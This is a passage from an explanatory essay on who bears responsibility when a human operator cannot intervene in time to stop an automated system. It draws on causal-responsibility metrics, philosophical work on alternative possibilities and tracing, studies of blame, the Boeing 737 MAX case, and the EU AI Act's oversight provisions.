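| Less accurate | Accurate, but red for 65% of sound items | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and average measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, which is impressive for predicting which conditions would produce larger shares. But a correlation can be high even when the levels are wrong, and less accurate people working with an accurate system had nearly four times the predicted share. These people overrated their own judgement and got worse results than if they had simply followed the light, so a large human share doesn't prove that oversight was good. The experiments also provide little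 evidence about deadlines, because each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds.

Nobody can compute this average from a single event. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) sets the human contribution at zero whenever the system alone chose and carried out the action, which includes the payment case. When a person made the choice, Douer and Meyer calculate how much of the information came from that person and how reasonable the choice was.

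In their example, a system's alarm alone implies a 72% chance of a real signal, while what the person sees implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person ignores the alarm, and this turns out to be right. The person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, yet ignoring the alarm gets the highest possible mark for reasonableness because it had the better expected result.

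### Taking away another person's options

A causal score for the officer reveals little about what the vendor did to the officer. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure how far one party's action shrinks the options of another. They designed the measure for traffic, where a car that pushes into a junction forces others to brake. In simplified form, it is

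(options under the default − options actually left) / options under the default

The default is what the first party was supposed to do. The full formula limits the result to between −1 and 1 and adds a tiny constant to the denominator in case the default leaves no options. In one simulation, an agent moves towards another and cuts the other's safe moves from six to five, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. The second agent moves away from the first and raises the first agent's safe moves from four to five, which gives −0.25. An agent that leaves another with no safe move scores 1.

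George and colleagues assume that everyone acts at the same time and knows the default, which is not true of a vendor and an officer. Their idea still helps if we count the presses that a person could make in time. If the vendor should have held the batch until 30 s, the officer could have stopped it by pressing at any of the 21 whole seconds from 9 to 29. The batch left at 8 s, which removed all 21 chances, so the vendor scores 21/21, or 1. Leaving at 15 s would have removed 15 of them and kept six, for a score of 15/21, or 0.71.

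The result depends on the default, much as the officer's score depended on the allowed press times. If the accepted practice were to send batches after 8 s, the officer would have no useful press under the default either, and the vendor would score 0. The investigator therefore needs a source for the default, such as the contract or a technical standard. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) later extended the measure to continuous movement, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extended it to groups of agents.

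### When failing to act is a cause

Many of the causes of a late click are things nobody did, such as lengthening the window or replacing it with an approval gate. An omission can be a cause just as an act can. If a doctor forgets to give a patient medicine on Monday that would have cured him by Tuesday, the patient is ill on Tuesday because of the omission.

Too many omissions can qualify as causes. Halpern imagines a patient in a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom is assigned to him. None of them treats him, and he would have recovered if any of them had. One solution is to leave the other 99 doctors out of the model. Another is to rank alternatives by how normal they are, and to count an event as a cause only if the alternative that reveals its effect is at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and no others, so only the assigned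 doctor's omission counts as a cause.

Duties help determine which omissions belong in the causal analysis, so the investigator has to establish role responsibility before finishing it. An accountant in the next office also failed to lengthen the payment window, but that was not the accountant's job. Even when someone neglects a duty, the omission may not have caused the loss. Suppose a supervisor had to review late holds every month and skipped the last review. Skipping it caused the loss only if the review would have led to a long enough window before the night of the loss. If the first late hold had occurred the day before the loss, a review two weeks earlier would have found nothing.

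The officer's failure to press by 7.5 s is also an omission. One reason to leave it out is that pressing in time would not have been normal, since a response within 4.5 s would have been faster than any in the trials. But Halpern says that rules and conventions, as well as frequency, can make an alternative normal. If the firm's manual required officers to respond within four seconds, someone could argue that pressing in time was normal even though it was impossible. Halpern admits that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. The investigator should first use the trial data to establish what people can do, and then use the manual only to choose among the alternatives that were possible.

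### Why a causal score is not a share of blame

The scores do not add up to 1, and converting them to percentages makes each party's share depend on who else is in the model, even though the results look like the shares that juries set. If the vendor's window and the head of payments' proposal were both but-for causes, each scores 1, and the five committee members add 5/3, for a total of about 3.67. The vendor's share is then 27%. If a clerk also had to forward the proposal to the committee, and nobody else would have done so, the clerk adds another 1 and the vendor's share falls to 21%, although the vendor's conduct is the same.

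A score also does not reflect how many others contributed when all of them were necessary. Chockler and Halpern note that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. A low score does not excuse anyone either. A score of 1/3 does not settle the moral question of whether a committee member may plead that one vote made no difference.

The score also leaves out what a person knew. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father scores 1, though few people would blame him. Chockler and Halpern try to account for knowledge with a "degree of blame", which averages the score over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. If ten marksmen fire and none knows which of them has the only live bullet, the one who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has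 a degree of blame of 1/10.

If a committee member expected a unanimous vote and saw a 30% chance that approval would lead to such a loss, the member's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1. If the trial results should have convinced the member that the chance was 90%, the degree of blame rises to 0.3. A lawyer would argue over whether to use what the member believed or what a careful reader of the results would have believed.

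Even this figure does not measure blameworthiness, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions they could have taken. They accept that moral judgement seems to need both.

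## Judging the operator

The usual defence of an operator who clicked too late is that they could not have prevented the outcome. Philosophers have long argued over when this defence works, and their examples help to show how much it excuses.

### The inability excuse

In the payment case, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they helped to bring it about or could have prevented it.
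2. The officer's press at 11 s did not help to bring about the loss, because the batch had left at 8 s.
3. The officer could not have prevented the loss after the alert, because that required a press within 4.5 s, and even the fastest person in the trials took 6 s.
4. The late press therefore gives no ground for blaming the officer for the loss.

This conclusion does not rule out that the officer did something wrong before the alert or after the press, or deserves blame for something other than the loss.

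The claim about when people deserve blame is related to the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives two moral arguments for the principle. The first is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid, although anyone who doubts the principle will probably doubt this too. The second is that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to end world hunger single-handed, because nobody can, but a person may have a duty to relieve as much of it as they can. By the same reasoning, the officer had no moral duty to press Hold within 4.5 s, whatever the firm's manual required, but did have a duty to respond as quickly as they reasonably could.

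Whether someone could have acted differently also depends on what "could" means. In the encyclopedia's example, a man hands his wallet to a mugger who threatens to kill him. He could have refused, since he controlled his own arm, but no reasonable person would have. A similar doubt can arise about whether an officer could have clicked in time. The people in the trials presumably read the alert before they pressed. If the firm had told its officers to hold every flagged batch at once and read the alert afterwards, they might have needed much less than 6 s, and the investigator would have to run new trials of that faster response before accepting the excuse.

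### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) is the most famous attack on the principle. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will interfere, by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him, because his inability to do otherwise played no part in what he did.

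If Frankfurt is right, "I could not have done otherwise" is not always an excuse. The officer's defence doesn't depend on that excuse always working, because it accepts that people can deserve blame for outcomes they helped to bring about. If Jones sent a fraudulent payment, the money left because he sent it, without Black intervening, whereas the officer's press did not cause any payment to be sent.

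Frankfurt proposes a replacement principle, under which people are not responsible for what they did if they did it "only because" they could not have done otherwise. This principle excuses an officer who was trying to stop the batch and failed only because there was too little time. An officer who recognised the fault and didn't care would have let the batch go even with an hour to spare, so the short window does not explain why they never tried. It does not excuse their indifference, but it may still excuse them from blame for the loss.

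### Failing to prevent what nobody could prevent

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) discusses examples that Fischer had earlier published with Mark Ravizza. John, walking on a beach, sees a child struggling in the water and believes he could easily save the child, but can't be bothered. In "Shark", a patrol of sharks that John knows nothing about would have eaten him on the way. In "Sloth", there are no sharks, but the child drowns one second after John decides not to help. Fischer holds John responsible for not trying in both cases, but not for failing to save the child. "Sloth" closely resembles a late click, except that John behaved far worse than an officer who tried.

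Fischer denies that John's inability to save the child explains this verdict, because of examples like one from Alison McIntyre. In her example, a forest ranger has a duty to start a small fire that would stop a larger one, but is too lazy to do it. If the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet, the ranger does not seem responsible for the spread of the larger fire. But suppose the fuel and matches are fine, and a neurologist is secretly ready to change the ranger's mind if the ranger seriously considers acting. The ranger still could not have stopped the larger fire, yet does seem responsible.

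Fischer answers that responsibility requires what he calls guidance control. For an omission, this means that the person's failure to act came from their own ability to respond to reasons, and that acting would have changed the outcome. To check the second condition, we keep the process that actually produced the outcome and ignore anything that was only waiting to interfere. The neurologist never interfered, so we ignore the neurologist, and the ranger's small fire would have worked. Wet matches were part of the actual situation, so we don't ignore them.

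The batch's departure at 8 s was also part of the actual situation, so an officer who saw the alert and didn't care is to blame for not trying, as John is, but not for the loss.

Swenson, in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that there is no principled difference between sharks already in the water, sharks in a pen and an irresistible urge that would have stopped John from helping, so if the first excuses John, the others do too. Cova (2017) replies that this argument ignores two basic conditions for responsibility, performance and explanation. This dispute matters little for late clicks, because Swenson starts from the view that the sharks excuse John, and his argument would excuse more people.

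### Fault before the alert

An operator who could not act in time may still be to blame for getting into that position. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. Even if Dan had no control over the car at that moment, he is responsible for the collision because it traces back to his drinking. Tracing responsibility this way works only if he controlled whether he got drunk, and knew or should have known that getting drunk might well lead to such an accident.

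Suppose the payment window had been longer and the officer had 11.5 s to respond, enough for seven of the ten people in the trials. Earlier in the shift, the officer had muted the alert sound to watch a film, and so noticed the alert only after 10 s, too late to read it and respond. But the officer chose to mute the sound and knew what the alerts were for, so blame for the loss may well be fair. The same reasoning applies to the Tempe operator, who looked away while there was still time to brake.

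In the original payment case, tracing couldn't connect the officer to the loss even if the officer had muted the sound or come to work drunk, because a sober officer listening for the alert would also have been too late. An earlier fault makes someone blameworthy for an outcome only if they could have prevented it had they not committed the fault.

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objects that many examples of tracing that seem good fail the knowledge requirement. One of his examples, quoted in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe, 2018), closely resembles what can happen to an operator. Paulina sees an alligator approaching her two-year-old son, freezes, and recovers only after it has taken him. She had known since childhood that she was afraid of animals like this, and could have had therapy. But when she last thought about her fear, she had no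 children and no reason to expect that it would ever affect a child. Vargas concludes that philosophers must abandon tracing, refine the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply to another of his examples, in which a teenager deliberately becomes a jerk to attract girls and, in middle age, lays off employees cruelly. At fifteen he could not have foreseen those layoffs, but he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and they think this is enough to make him responsible. But almost anything is foreseeable if described broadly enough. Suppose the officer once worked in the firm's archive and turned down a course on staying calm under pressure. The officer could have foreseen being worse at some future job, but that seems far too little to make them responsible for freezing at an alert years later.

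A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the person could have foreseen the kind of harm that the neglected precaution was meant to prevent. The officer who muted the sound could have foreseen missing a faulty payment, even without knowing its date or amount. The archive worker, like Paulina, had no reason to expect any such harm.

Some philosophers avoid tracing. Flummer reports in *In Defense of Tracing* that Matt King explains the same cases by recklessness or negligence, and that Andrew Khoury argues that people are never responsible for the consequences of their actions. *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025) argues that earlier conduct can make someone culpable for a later harm, but only because it caused the harm, not because guilt passes from one moment to the next. On any of these views, an investigator would have to find out when the officer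 muted the sound and what they knew then. Khoury would say that the officer is to blame only for muting it, however much money the firm then lost.

### Approving something that has already happened

A late click can also be an approval. Suppose that at 11 seconds the officer recognises the fault but presses Release instead of Hold, because a friend at the receiving company has promised to share the money. The click has no effect because the batch has already gone out.

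This resembles a failed attempt, like that of a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. The pickpocket took nothing but deserves blame for trying to steal. In Fischer's similar example about an omission, Sue believes she could end a drought by dancing, but refuses because she hates the local farmers. She may be to blame for not trying to help them, but not for the drought. Similarly, the officer is to blame for trying to assist a fraud, but did not cause the loss.

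People disagree about whether a failed attempt deserves as much blame as a successful one. Someone who thinks it does may judge this officer as harshly as one whose press sent the money, but because of the officer's intention, not the loss. An officer who pressed Release from habit, without reading the alert, had no such intention and was at most careless. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator needs evidence from outside the log about what the officer saw and believed, such as messages to the friend.

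Someone who approves an action knowing it has already happened is not attempting anything. The closest comparison is ratification in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. If an employee signs a contract in the firm's name without authority and the firm later approves it, the contract generally binds the firm as if it had given permission beforehand. The approval has this effect even though it did not cause the employee to sign. In common-law countries, the firm must normally know the important facts when it approves, and whoever approves on its behalf must have the power to do so.

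These two requirements also help us judge late signatures morally. A manager who examines the receipt for a card purchase and then signs for it has accepted the purchase, and can fairly be asked to defend it. Signing a pile of forms unread doesn't amount to accepting any particular one, though it may be a fault in itself. A duty officer whose only power is to stop payments usually cannot approve one on the firm's behalf.

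Someone who knowingly approves the purchase after it has been made, even with all the facts, becomes answerable for it but did not cause it. They may cause a further loss if their signature leads colleagues to stop trying to recover the money. Backdating the signature is a separate wrong because it falsifies a record.

### What the operator does next

An operator who clicks too late usually still has duties. If the receiving bank would return the money on request within an hour, the officer still has time to call. An officer who sees that the hold has failed and tells no one has helped make the loss permanent. The officer can be excused for the batch leaving, since they were unable to stop it, but not for failing to call.

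The officer should report the late press even when the money cannot be recovered, because the firm needs to know that its window is too short. An officer who did not report several earlier late presses may share the blame for this loss if a report would have led the firm to lengthen the window. If the officer did report them, they have a good defence, and the managers should explain why they did nothing.

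### If the officer had been away from the desk

Suppose the officer had left the desk without permission, and nobody pressed anything. The firm would have lost the same 2.4 million euros.

Most people would judge the absent officer more harshly than the one who pressed at 11 s, and in one respect they would be right. Although the absence made no difference to this loss, the officer neglected a duty and left the firm exposed to any alert that did allow enough time. If the officer believed that someone at the desk could stop a faulty payment, leaving also showed little concern for the people whose money it was.

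The firm can test its reaction by asking what it would have done if the officer had left the desk on a night when every payment was correct. If it would have given a written warning, then a written warning is appropriate here too. The officer's absence did not cause the loss of 2.4 million, so the firm has no reason to punish the officer for it. This holds even for someone who approves of giving a heavier sentence to a driver who runs a red light and kills someone than to one who hits nobody. Courts usually do this, and whether it is fair is disputed, but the driver's carelessness did cause the death.

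### Why people blame the operator anyway

In practice, the operator often takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. In Elish's account, the person's humiliation or punishment protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone planned it.

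One of her two main historical cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

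The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that were still running. For more than sixteen hours the reactor did not have adequate cooling, and over a third of its core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated it described problems throughout the system and called for better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish argues that this emphasis drew attention away from the managers, who had kept the reactor running even though the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time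 and money.

Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. Their best defence was that their instruments had misled them, whereas the payments officer's best defence is that pressing the button made no difference. Her other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447, also involves operator mistakes. Two well-known accidents can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Calling someone a moral crumple zone also does not prove that the blame was undeserved, since that still depends on what the person could have done.

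*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

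| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Story in which swerving would kill one person instead of five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The ratings in the first three studies combine blame with causal responsibility. People rated the human more harshly than the machine in all three, but the difference was only 2.6 points in the largest and most representative sample, which is too little to explain much by itself. People also rated the machine less harshly when a human was involved. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver scored 57 with a human supervisor and 68 with a machine supervisor.

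Having the last chance to act had a small effect on blame that changed direction between studies, so participants seem to have blamed the human driver because they were human rather than because they acted last. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. This is encouraging for investigators because it suggests that people will take account of a clear finding about who erred. But both drivers in the main comparison could have saved the pedestrian, so these studies do not show how people judge someone who had no chance to do so.

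Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to that question in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which an automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention, had been distracted by the car's entertainment system or had let their mind wander, and each kind of inattention had lasted either a short or a long time.

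Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to take control, but did not hold them less responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points below the driver and its manufacturer about 56 points below. They judged drivers whose minds had wandered about as harshly as those who had chosen to read the news. Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch between blame and ability a "culpability gap", a term they take from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

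The finding is striking but has two weaknesses. Distraction was the only thing that made drivers in the stories less able to react, and no story stated that even an attentive driver would have been too late. The question was also broad, asking how "responsible" each party was. Many participants explained that the driver was supposed to supervise the car or had chosen to use it. They may have meant that the driver had a duty, which is true, rather than that the driver deserved most of the blame.

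Workers can also face complaints about decisions they never made. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who use AI at work. Six were clinicians who made the final decisions themselves, five were in management roles and were expected to follow the system's output, and five worked in banking and had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had made. One banking worker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another could only apologize to a customer who was refused when someone in a very similar situation had been approved. Two branch managers said the system gave them little opportunity to take into account that a bankruptcy had been caused by medical bills or a natural disaster.

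Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning the worker must answer for a decision that someone or something else has the power to make. The sixteen interviews show how a firm can make someone look responsible just by putting them in front of the customer, though they can't show how widespread the asymmetry is. The customer is right to want an explanation, but the bank owes it, and the employee can give one only if the bank supplies the reasons.

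### The case for blaming operators

There are serious reasons to hold operators partly responsible. An officer who knows that a late press will always be excused has less reason to watch the screen, and might delay on purpose to avoid a difficult decision. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers could learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. They also mention suspicions that some judges rely on risk scores when releasing defendants because this makes the judges less responsible if a defendant reoffends. Operators have also usually agreed to supervise, much as participants in Beckers and colleagues' study thought the driver had.

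There are good reasons to hold operators responsible for what they control. The prospect of blame can keep an officer at the desk with the sound on, and an officer who deliberately waits while there is still time to stop a payment deserves blame for the result. But neither the threat of blame nor having agreed to do the job will make an officer who needs 6 s respond in 4.5 s, or keep that officer constantly attentive. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods, and that drivers can lose concentration without noticing.

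Blaming the operator also changes other people's incentives. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when a human driver has also made a mistake, which would give them less reason to improve their cars. If the payments firm punishes the officer for the 2.4 million, the vendor has less reason to lengthen the window, and other officers have a reason to hide their late presses. The firm can encourage alertness more fairly by checking attendance and response times on ordinary nights, and by rewarding officers who report that an alert came too late.

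## What designers and authorisers owed

The duty officer had only 4.5 s to stop the batch because the vendor built the system that way and the committee approved it. They made those decisions before the system went into use, when they could still run tests and ask questions. It is fair to expect more care from them than from someone reacting to an alert.

### The design decisions that make a click useful

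Five design decisions largely settle whether a click can change the outcome.

| Decision | What a careful designer tests | Record that should exist |
|---|---|---|
| When the warning comes | How long before the point of no return it reaches the operator's screen, and how often it is false | Alert times and false-alarm rates for each threshold considered |
| How long the veto window is | Response times of people like the future operators, doing the real task, and the delay before a command works | Every response time, including failures to respond, and the reason for the length chosen |
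| What happens if nobody responds | A run with nobody at the desk | The default, who chose it and what the alternative would have cost |
| Whether the action can be undone | A real reversal, from request to completion | How many reversals succeeded and how long they took |
| What the screen shows | Whether trained people find the fault among the usual other alerts | The version of the screen tested and the mistakes people made |

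In the payment case, the alert came 3 s after the batch joined the queue. If the software needed that time to check the batch, the vendor could have started the 8 s countdown when the check finished. The officer would then have had 7.5 s to respond. If the trial times were the ten used earlier, which ranged from 6 to 26 s, two of the ten people would have been fast enough.

The batch would have had to wait 15.5 s after the alert for nine of the ten to succeed, including the half-second before a hold works, and 26.5 s for all ten. Even ten successes out of ten would be weak evidence that the window is long enough, because a window too short for 26% of operators would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators can respond in time, a designer would have to test about 59 people without a failure.

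The vendor could have avoided much of this testing by having the system hold flagged batches until someone approved them and send all the others automatically. Suppose one flagged batch in 50 is faulty and would lose 2.4 million euros if sent, while holding a good batch costs 5,000 euros. Sending a flagged batch when nobody responds then costs 48,000 euros on average, and holding it costs 4,900.

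Operators also need a control they are willing to use. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, points out that people tend to avoid an emergency stop if it disrupts work and restarting is slow. Herrmann proposes controls that interrupt an automated process briefly and then let it resume. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off their automatic braking when cars cut in ahead of them, and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A better button would suspend the braking for a set time and signal when the braking came back on.

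If pressing Hold froze all three queues until an engineer restarted them, an officer would have good reason to hesitate and would need more time. A trial in which pressing the button has no consequences will therefore underestimate how long people take. Herrmann also recommends that people be able to reach the control quickly, see who is in control and undo what they have done, and that the system record each intervention, because frequent interventions suggest that the system needs a permanent change. These recommendations are sensible, but Herrmann derives them from general design principles and notes that no empirical study has yet established such requirements, so a designer who follows them still has to test the result.

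Some actions, such as an automated car's emergency braking, cannot wait for a person. The designer has to provide a safeguard for them that works without one, and should not describe the driver as the safeguard.

### What an authoriser should have demanded

A committee that reads "a duty officer can hold any batch" in a proposal learns only that a button exists. To judge whether the button protects anyone, the committee needs to know how long the officer has to act and the full range of response times. It also needs to know who ran the trials, whether the workload matched the planned job, and whether anyone tested the hold command on the system as the firm would use it.

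The members should also ask how much the firm would lose with no officer at all. Suppose the firm expects two faulty batches a year, each worth 2.4 million euros. Under the proposal's assumption that the officer stops nine in ten, the expected loss is 0.48 million a year. If the officer can stop none, it is 4.8 million, and a committee that relied on the first figure would have accepted ten times the risk it thought.

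The committee in the payment case had read the trial results. If the proposal also gave the available time, the members could have seen that the 6 s in the trial results was longer than the 4.5 s available. In that case, they failed in their own duty by counting the officer as a safeguard, and they deserve blame for approving the system on that basis. If the head of payments left out the available time, he or she deserves more of the blame, although a careful member would have asked for it.

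Wrongly counting the officer as a safeguard caused the loss only if correcting that mistake would have changed the decision. A committee might knowingly accept an expected loss of 4.8 million a year because faster payments earn the firm more than that. The mistake would then have made no difference to the loss, but the members would still have given a false impression to the officer and to any client or auditor who relied on their approval.

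### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on a human response they had not adequately tested. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats.

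Boeing assumed that if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated stabiliser control, activated by mistake, pilots would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the four-second figure to FAA guidance. It quotes an international review by aviation authorities that found no studies supporting that guidance.

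According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed a timely pilot response when it rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Under that rating, MCAS did not need backup features such as a second sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single sensor failure could activate it.

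Boeing tested pilots in simulator sessions that reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other effects of a failed sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on the real flights had to interpret all of these at once. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the tail for 9 s. The captain first used the switches on his control wheel about 12 s after the movement began, three times the assumed response time, and only partly reversed it.

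Boeing already had evidence that pilots could be slow to react. In November 2012, a Boeing engineer described a simulator test in which one pilot, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and rated the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, since perhaps "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Six versions of an internal document, dated from 2015 to 2018, repeated the slow-response finding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

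One slow test pilot does not show how often airline pilots would be slow. The test also took place in a tightening turn, whereas the "major" rating covered normal flight, so the result does not directly contradict the rating. But it was a clear reason to test more pilots with all the alerts present. In the internal document, the rating of less than catastrophic also depended on teamwork and "pilot training to recognize the runaway". Boeing removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manuals, which made that condition harder to meet.

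The MAX differs from the payment case because its pilots had minutes to act. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, used the cutout switches after several MCAS activations and landed safely, so a late response did not make a crash certain. Boeing's failure was assuming that pilots would respond promptly and correctly.

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, under a system that lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Insurance Journal (2020), citing a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. At least four of the Boeing employees who could give approval on the FAA's behalf had prepared, approved or received the document describing the slow response.

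The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the system did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* that the safety assessment Boeing sent to the FAA lacked key assumptions about pilots' reactions. This omission reduces the FAA's blame for missing the problem, but the agency had chosen to depend on Boeing to point out what mattered.

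Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA checked compliance itself instead of delegating the work, HSToday reported, and it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that even during this recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times. An authoriser therefore needs to know who was present at a trial as well as the reaction times it recorded.

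### The criminal cases and the Delaware ruling

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading FAA officials about MCAS. The department agreed to suspend the prosecution in return for Boeing paying more than $2.5 billion. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the plea deal.

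In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 of defrauding Boeing's airline customers.

These cases were about deception, and neither required a court to decide whether the four-second assumption was careless. The acquittal therefore does not show that the design was sound, nor do Boeing's payments show that any particular engineer was to blame for it.

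In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a lawsuit that shareholders had brought on Boeing's behalf against its directors, accusing them of failing to oversee the safety of the company's aircraft. Under Delaware law, such a claim succeeds only if the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system that would inform them of the company's central risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings from the system they had.

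The court held that the shareholders had alleged enough on both grounds for the claim to proceed. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety and did not require managers to report on it. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem.

At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and no trial tested them. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the claim belonged to the company and not to the families of the dead. The ruling required directors to try in good faith to ensure that news of a serious safety problem would reach them, but it did not require them to understand MCAS.

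### Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several design duties legally binding for providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring or medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is usually the designer's company. Deployers have separate duties.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add controls for risks it cannot remove, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could have lengthened a veto window could not meet this duty merely by telling operators to act quickly. The provider must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance,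 which for a veto window might include the share of operators who must be able to stop a faulty action.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. The provider must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place.

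The article sets no minimum response time, but people who cannot press a stop button in time can hardly oversee the action it was meant to stop effectively. Baum and Laux similarly read the article as requiring a real capacity to intervene. They argue that oversight should substantially reduce the system's risks, but admit that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". A provider and a regulator could therefore disagree over whether a response window that is long enough for 80% of operators complies.

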